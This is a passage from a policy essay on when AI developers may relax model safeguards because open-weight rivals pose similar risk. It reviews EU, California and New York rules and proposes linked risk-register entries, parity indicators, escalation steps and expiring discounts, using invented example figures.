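Commitment 5 covers safety measures such as filters and has no such exemption. Developers must ensure that the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. Williams and colleagues think the Code appears to permit comparisons with open models for security, but are less sure that it does for safety. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the uncertainty probably doesn't come only from outsiders misreading it.

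There are good reasons to read Commitment 5 strictly. This safety commitment lacks the exemption for open-weight rivals that the drafters included in the security commitment. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also states that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company that only copied its weakest competitor's safeguards would not meet that standard. But companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk under the Code, and one could argue that a risk is acceptable because it adds little to what open-weight models already make possible. The AI Office, which oversees these rules for the Commission, could settle the question by saying whether it accepts that argument.

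The Code also allows lighter procedures for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. OpenAI, for instance, does not plan to update its safety report on such a model at the usual six-month review. The reference model's own risks must be acceptable, so a company can't use a dangerous open-weight model as the reference.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer may therefore weaken its framework in response to a competitor, but it must publicly explain why. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

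This rule applies to changes in the framework, not to every change in safeguards. A developer that adds a marginal-risk clause has to justify it once. If it later uses the clause to relax a filter, it is following its framework, so the 30-day rule does not seem to apply. OpenAI's promise to announce any use of its clause therefore exceeds what this part of the law requires.

OpenAI's clause may also fall outside the rule because it is in the Preparedness Framework, not in the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with California's law. The 30-day rule clearly applies to the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI has promised to publish its reasons for material changes to that document within 30 days. It is less clear that OpenAI would have to justify a change to the Preparedness Framework, unless the change also affected how OpenAI follows the Frontier Governance Framework.

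SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk uses something close to a pre-AI baseline. It excludes the risk from information that a model provides if the public can already get that information in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for large general-purpose AI models. A developer can cite a textbook or a website to claim this exclusion, but not GLM-5.3. The exclusion concerns information, so it has less bearing on a model that carries out a cyberattack itself.

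The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Regulators would then have had to decide whether a risk could be reasonable because a rival's model already posed it. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, appears to drop the ban and to require, as California does, that developers publish and justify material changes to their frameworks.

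Neither state tells developers which baseline to use for their ratings. A company that complies with both states' laws may still face liability if it relaxes a safeguard and someone is harmed.

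## What a risk register should record

Suppose a company's risk register has a single figure for the danger of its model, and that figure falls from 2.7 to 0.5. The company may have made the model less capable of causing harm or improved its safeguards, or it may have done nothing while an open-weight model caught up. The register would show the same figure in each case, but total risk would differ. In the invented example, a safer model or better safeguards would have cut total risk from 4.2 to 2, which is the 1.5 that exists without the model plus the remaining 0.5. An open-weight model catching up would have raised it to 4.5.

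A cell for absolute risk, by contrast, stays at 3 when a rival releases an equal model, so a director who reads only that cell will not learn that the world has become more dangerous.

### Existing guidance

In its general guidelines, *Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says an organisation should identify risks "whether or not their sources are under its control". If it can't reduce a risk enough, it should record the risk and keep reviewing it. An AI company therefore needs to record the risk from rivals' models separately, because entries about its own models wouldn't cover it. ISO also advises analysts to consider how confident they are and to tell decision-makers about their assumptions. ISO confirmed the guidelines in 2023 and has marked them for revision.

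The guidelines don't list the fields of a register, but *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, offers a template for cybersecurity. Each entry describes a risk and gives its likelihood and impact, the planned response and its cost, the owner and the current status. A linked record holds details that would clutter the entry, such as assumptions and the dates of the last and next assessments. The template shows current risk, which takes existing protections into account. A developer that might relax its safeguards also needs to record the inherent risk, which is the risk without them.

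*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register for AI developers that includes inherent risk, residual risk, an action plan and measurements of how well the safeguards work. But for each risk, it suggests recording the level of the developer's riskiest model. Open-weight models usually match one of the developer's older models, so the register might never show the model that the developer wants to treat more leniently. A developer therefore needs an entry for every model still in use.

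None of these designs has a field for marginal risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a company that defines risk as marginal explain the definition and name the baseline. The register should also record the baseline's date.

Campos and colleagues describe the register as an internal tool for a company's employees. It is unclear whether any AI company has published one, so the design proposed below may differ from what companies already do.

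### Two linked entries

A register could hold two linked entries for each harm. The model entry describes one of the developer's models, and the environment entry describes the risk of the same harm with every available model counted. The tables show both entries for the invented example, assuming the safeguards remove 90% of the model's absolute risk. The dates and job titles are also invented.

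| Model entry | Before parity | After parity |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent absolute risk | 3 | 3 |
| Residual absolute risk | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Marginal risk without safeguards | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Marginal risk with safeguards | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Baseline for marginal risk | Open-weight models available on 1 March | Open-weight models available on 1 September |
| Evidence for parity | None; open-weight models did clearly worse in February | An outside test in September found a match |
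| Confidence | Medium | Medium for absolute risk, low for marginal risk |
| Owner | Head of cyber misuse | Head of cyber misuse |
| Expiry date of marginal figures | 1 June | 1 December |

| Environment entry | Before parity | After parity |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Total risk if the developer removed its safeguards | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Total risk if the developer withdrew its model | 1.5 | 4 |
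| Trend | Rising slowly | Up 2.5 since March |
| Possible responses | Give vetted defenders early access | Admit more defenders, pay for repairs to widely used software, warn likely targets |
| Owner | Head of external risk | Head of external risk |
| Next review | 1 June | 1 December |

With safeguards, the model's marginal risk is 0.1, not 0.3, because some people who get past the safeguards could do the same harm with an open-weight model.

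A director who reads both entries can see that the model hasn't changed, that its safeguards work as well as before, and that the 2.5 increase in total risk came entirely from outside the company. The director can also see that removing the safeguards would raise marginal risk from 0.1 to 0.5, which might look tolerable, but would raise absolute risk tenfold, from 0.3 to 3. The model's rating would depend on its inherent absolute risk, so the rating would not fall after parity.

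Each figure needs its own note on confidence, because marginal risk is a small difference between two large estimates. If both totals after parity could be wrong by 10%, the total with the unprotected model lies between 4.05 and 4.95, and the total without the model lies between 3.6 and 4.4. The marginal figure could then be anything from −0.35 to 1.35. Errors that affect both totals in the same way would partly cancel out. Even so, the developer would do better to estimate the difference directly, for instance by studying how many of the attackers it blocks switch to another model, and check the result against the totals. A real register would also use ranges or broad levels, since nobody can measure these risks to one decimal place.

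### Counting each change once

The same open-weight release can lead one person at a company to lower a model's risk rating because its marginal risk has fallen, and another to raise it because the world has become more dangerous. The rating ends up roughly where it started, and later readers can't tell that it was ever changed.

To avoid this, staff should record the release once, in the environment entry, and give it a reference number. They can then calculate the marginal figures in the model entry as 0.5 without safeguards (4.5 − 4) and 0.1 with them (4.1 − 4). The release alone is no reason to change the absolute figures.

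Other events can change absolute risk and total risk together. Suppose defenders become so busy that every attack does 10% more harm. Without the developer's safeguards, total risk after parity rises from 4.5 to 4.95 and the model's absolute risk rises from 3 to 3.3. The new total already includes the extra harm done with the developer's model, so adding another 0.3 to get 5.25 would count that harm twice. The analyst should raise the absolute figure to 3.3, cite the event in the environment entry as the reason, and leave the total at 4.95.

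Adding whole entries together causes a larger error of the same kind. Total risk already includes the risk from the developer's model, so 4.5 and 3 should not be added to get 7.5. A company can't add up the absolute risks of its own models either, because one attacker may be able to use any of them. ISO advises organisations to decide how they will account for combinations of risks when they set their criteria. That decision matters when a company merges its registers, as NIST (2025) describes for cybersecurity. An AI developer should estimate the combined risk from all its models instead of adding up the entries.

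### A key risk indicator for parity

A key risk indicator is a tracked measurement that triggers a review when it crosses a set value. Campos and colleagues pair each indicator with a required level of protection. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test needs a certain level of security to keep the risk of large economic damage below 1% a year. They also recommend tracking some indicators outside the company, such as the use of language models in cybercrime.

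An indicator for parity would be another external one. The register should specify:

- the harm;
- the test, such as a private set of simulated network attacks, with the open-weight model's refusals removed and the developer's safeguards switched off;
- who ran the test, preferably an outside body such as CAISI or AISI;
- the margin that counts as a match.

A margin can be large even when the difference in test scores is not statistically significant, so a rule that treats the models as equal in that case is too loose. Suppose the developer's model completes 60 of 100 tasks and the open-weight model completes 50. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but the open-weight model could still be much worse.

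Drug regulators handle the same problem with non-inferiority trials, in which a company must show that its drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a preset margin. An AI developer could set its margin at five percentage points. Even if both models completed 60% of the tasks, the tester would need about 740 tasks to rule out a larger gap, or fewer if the models tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Testers have few long simulated attacks, so it may be some time before anyone can show that two models match on them. Until then, the developer should not claim a discount that depends on such a match.

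The indicator therefore needs two trigger values. Staff should update the environment entry when an open-weight model is no longer significantly worse. They should treat the developer's model as matched only when a test has ruled out a gap of more than five points. After the 100-task test, they would record that the world may have become more dangerous, but they would not yet discount the risk of their own model.

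The model entry should record any evidence that blocked attackers are switching to the open-weight model separately from the test result.

### Three steps of escalation

Crossing a trigger value should start a review and should never relax a safeguard automatically. The company could then escalate the matter in three steps:

1. The owners of both entries review their figures within two weeks. They can strengthen safeguards immediately but can't relax any.
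2. If the review leads to a proposal to relax a safeguard, or if total risk has risen sharply, a senior executive who owns neither entry decides what to do.
3. If a decision would push the model's residual absolute risk above a set limit, the board has to approve it.

Suppose the board's limit is 1. Relaxing one filter might raise residual absolute risk from 0.3 to 0.5, which the senior executive could approve. Removing all the safeguards would raise it to 3 and require a board vote. The limit applies to the level of risk, not the size of each change, so it also guards against risk creep. If the company relaxed its safeguards in steps of 0.2, the fourth step would raise residual risk to 1.1 and the board would have to decide. Unlike Anthropic's rule on board approval, the limit would apply whichever argument the company used.

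Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues recommend specifying the possible outcomes of an evaluation beforehand. For a matched model, these might be to keep the safeguards, strengthen them, relax a named one or withdraw the model. Recording these options in advance makes it harder for people in a meeting to treat a lower marginal risk figure as permission to relax every safeguard.

The second step depends on someone senior and independent enough to refuse. Campos and colleagues recommend a senior executive who is responsible for the risk management process but makes none of the risk decisions. That executive could challenge whoever makes the decision in the second step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that few AI companies have committed to such a role. Across the 12 companies assessed, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies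 scored 0% on involving internal auditors. The scores measure what companies had published in their frameworks by late 2025, so actual practice may be better.

### When the developer releases a stronger model

One model's discount shouldn't carry over to its successor. Suppose the developer replaces its matched model with a stronger one. In a world with no other AI, the new model would raise risk from 1 to 6, an absolute risk of 5. In a world with today's open-weight models, it would raise risk from 4 to 6.2, a marginal risk of 2.2. The old model's marginal risk was a sixth of its absolute risk. If staff applied that ratio to the new model, they would record a marginal risk of about 0.8, less than half the correct figure.

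If the developer keeps the old model in use, it should also reassess that model and suspend any discount until it has done so, because weaker protection for the old model could expose the new one.

The baseline for marginal risk should exclude the developer's own models. Otherwise, each release would make the developer's earlier models look less dangerous. If a developer offered two identical models and nobody else had anything similar, each would appear to add no risk when compared with the other, even though withdrawing both could greatly reduce the risk.

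### A discount that outlives its evidence

Suppose the developer relaxes a filter in September because an open-weight model has matched its own. In November, the developer gives its model new tools that double the model's success at network attacks. The open-weight model no longer matches it, but the filter is still relaxed.

Under the proposed design, the developer should reassess the model when it adds the tools. If staff forget, the marginal figures still expire on 1 December, and the developer then has to restore the filter unless new evidence supports keeping it relaxed. The outdated discount therefore lasts a few weeks, when it might otherwise have lasted for years.

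The expiry date only works if the company restores the safeguard by default. Customers will have got used to the looser filter, and a manager who can extend the date with a signature will probably do so. An extension should require new evidence, but not always a repeat of the whole test. If the developer's own model hasn't changed, the match will usually still hold, and a short check of the original result may be enough.

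The company should also keep every old version of the entry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell this from legitimate adaptation without a log of changes. An auditor who sees only the latest figures in a register would have the same problem.

### An environment entry that nobody owns

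ISO's *Risk management* (2021), a draft vocabulary, defines a risk owner as someone with both accountability and authority to manage a risk. No employee has authority over the models that other companies release. Any employee could therefore reasonably refuse to own the environment entry, and it would become a list of worrying news that nobody acts on.

The owner should be responsible for the company's response, not for whether total risk falls, which the owner can't control. The owner should also have the budget and authority to carry out that response. For example, the entry might commit the company to giving 50 more organisations access to its defensive tools by a certain date, and the owner can be held to that promise. If the owner misses a review, the matter should go straight to the senior executive.

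Linking the entries also gives product managers who want a discount a reason to keep the environment entry current, because the marginal figures that depend on it are invalid if it is out of date. But they also have a reason to exaggerate the risk from other companies' models. If they raised the estimate for a world without the developer's model from 4 to 4.3 and left the total at 4.5, marginal risk would fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

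The owner of the environment entry should therefore not report to the product team, and should use outside evidence where possible. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that society accepts risk from all AI companies collectively. It suggests that bodies such as government AI security institutes should supply information about the wider environment, which a single developer is badly placed to collect.

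When nobody wants a discount, product managers have no reason to care whether the environment entry is current. The company then relies on the senior executive to notice a missed review, even though total risk may be rising quickly.
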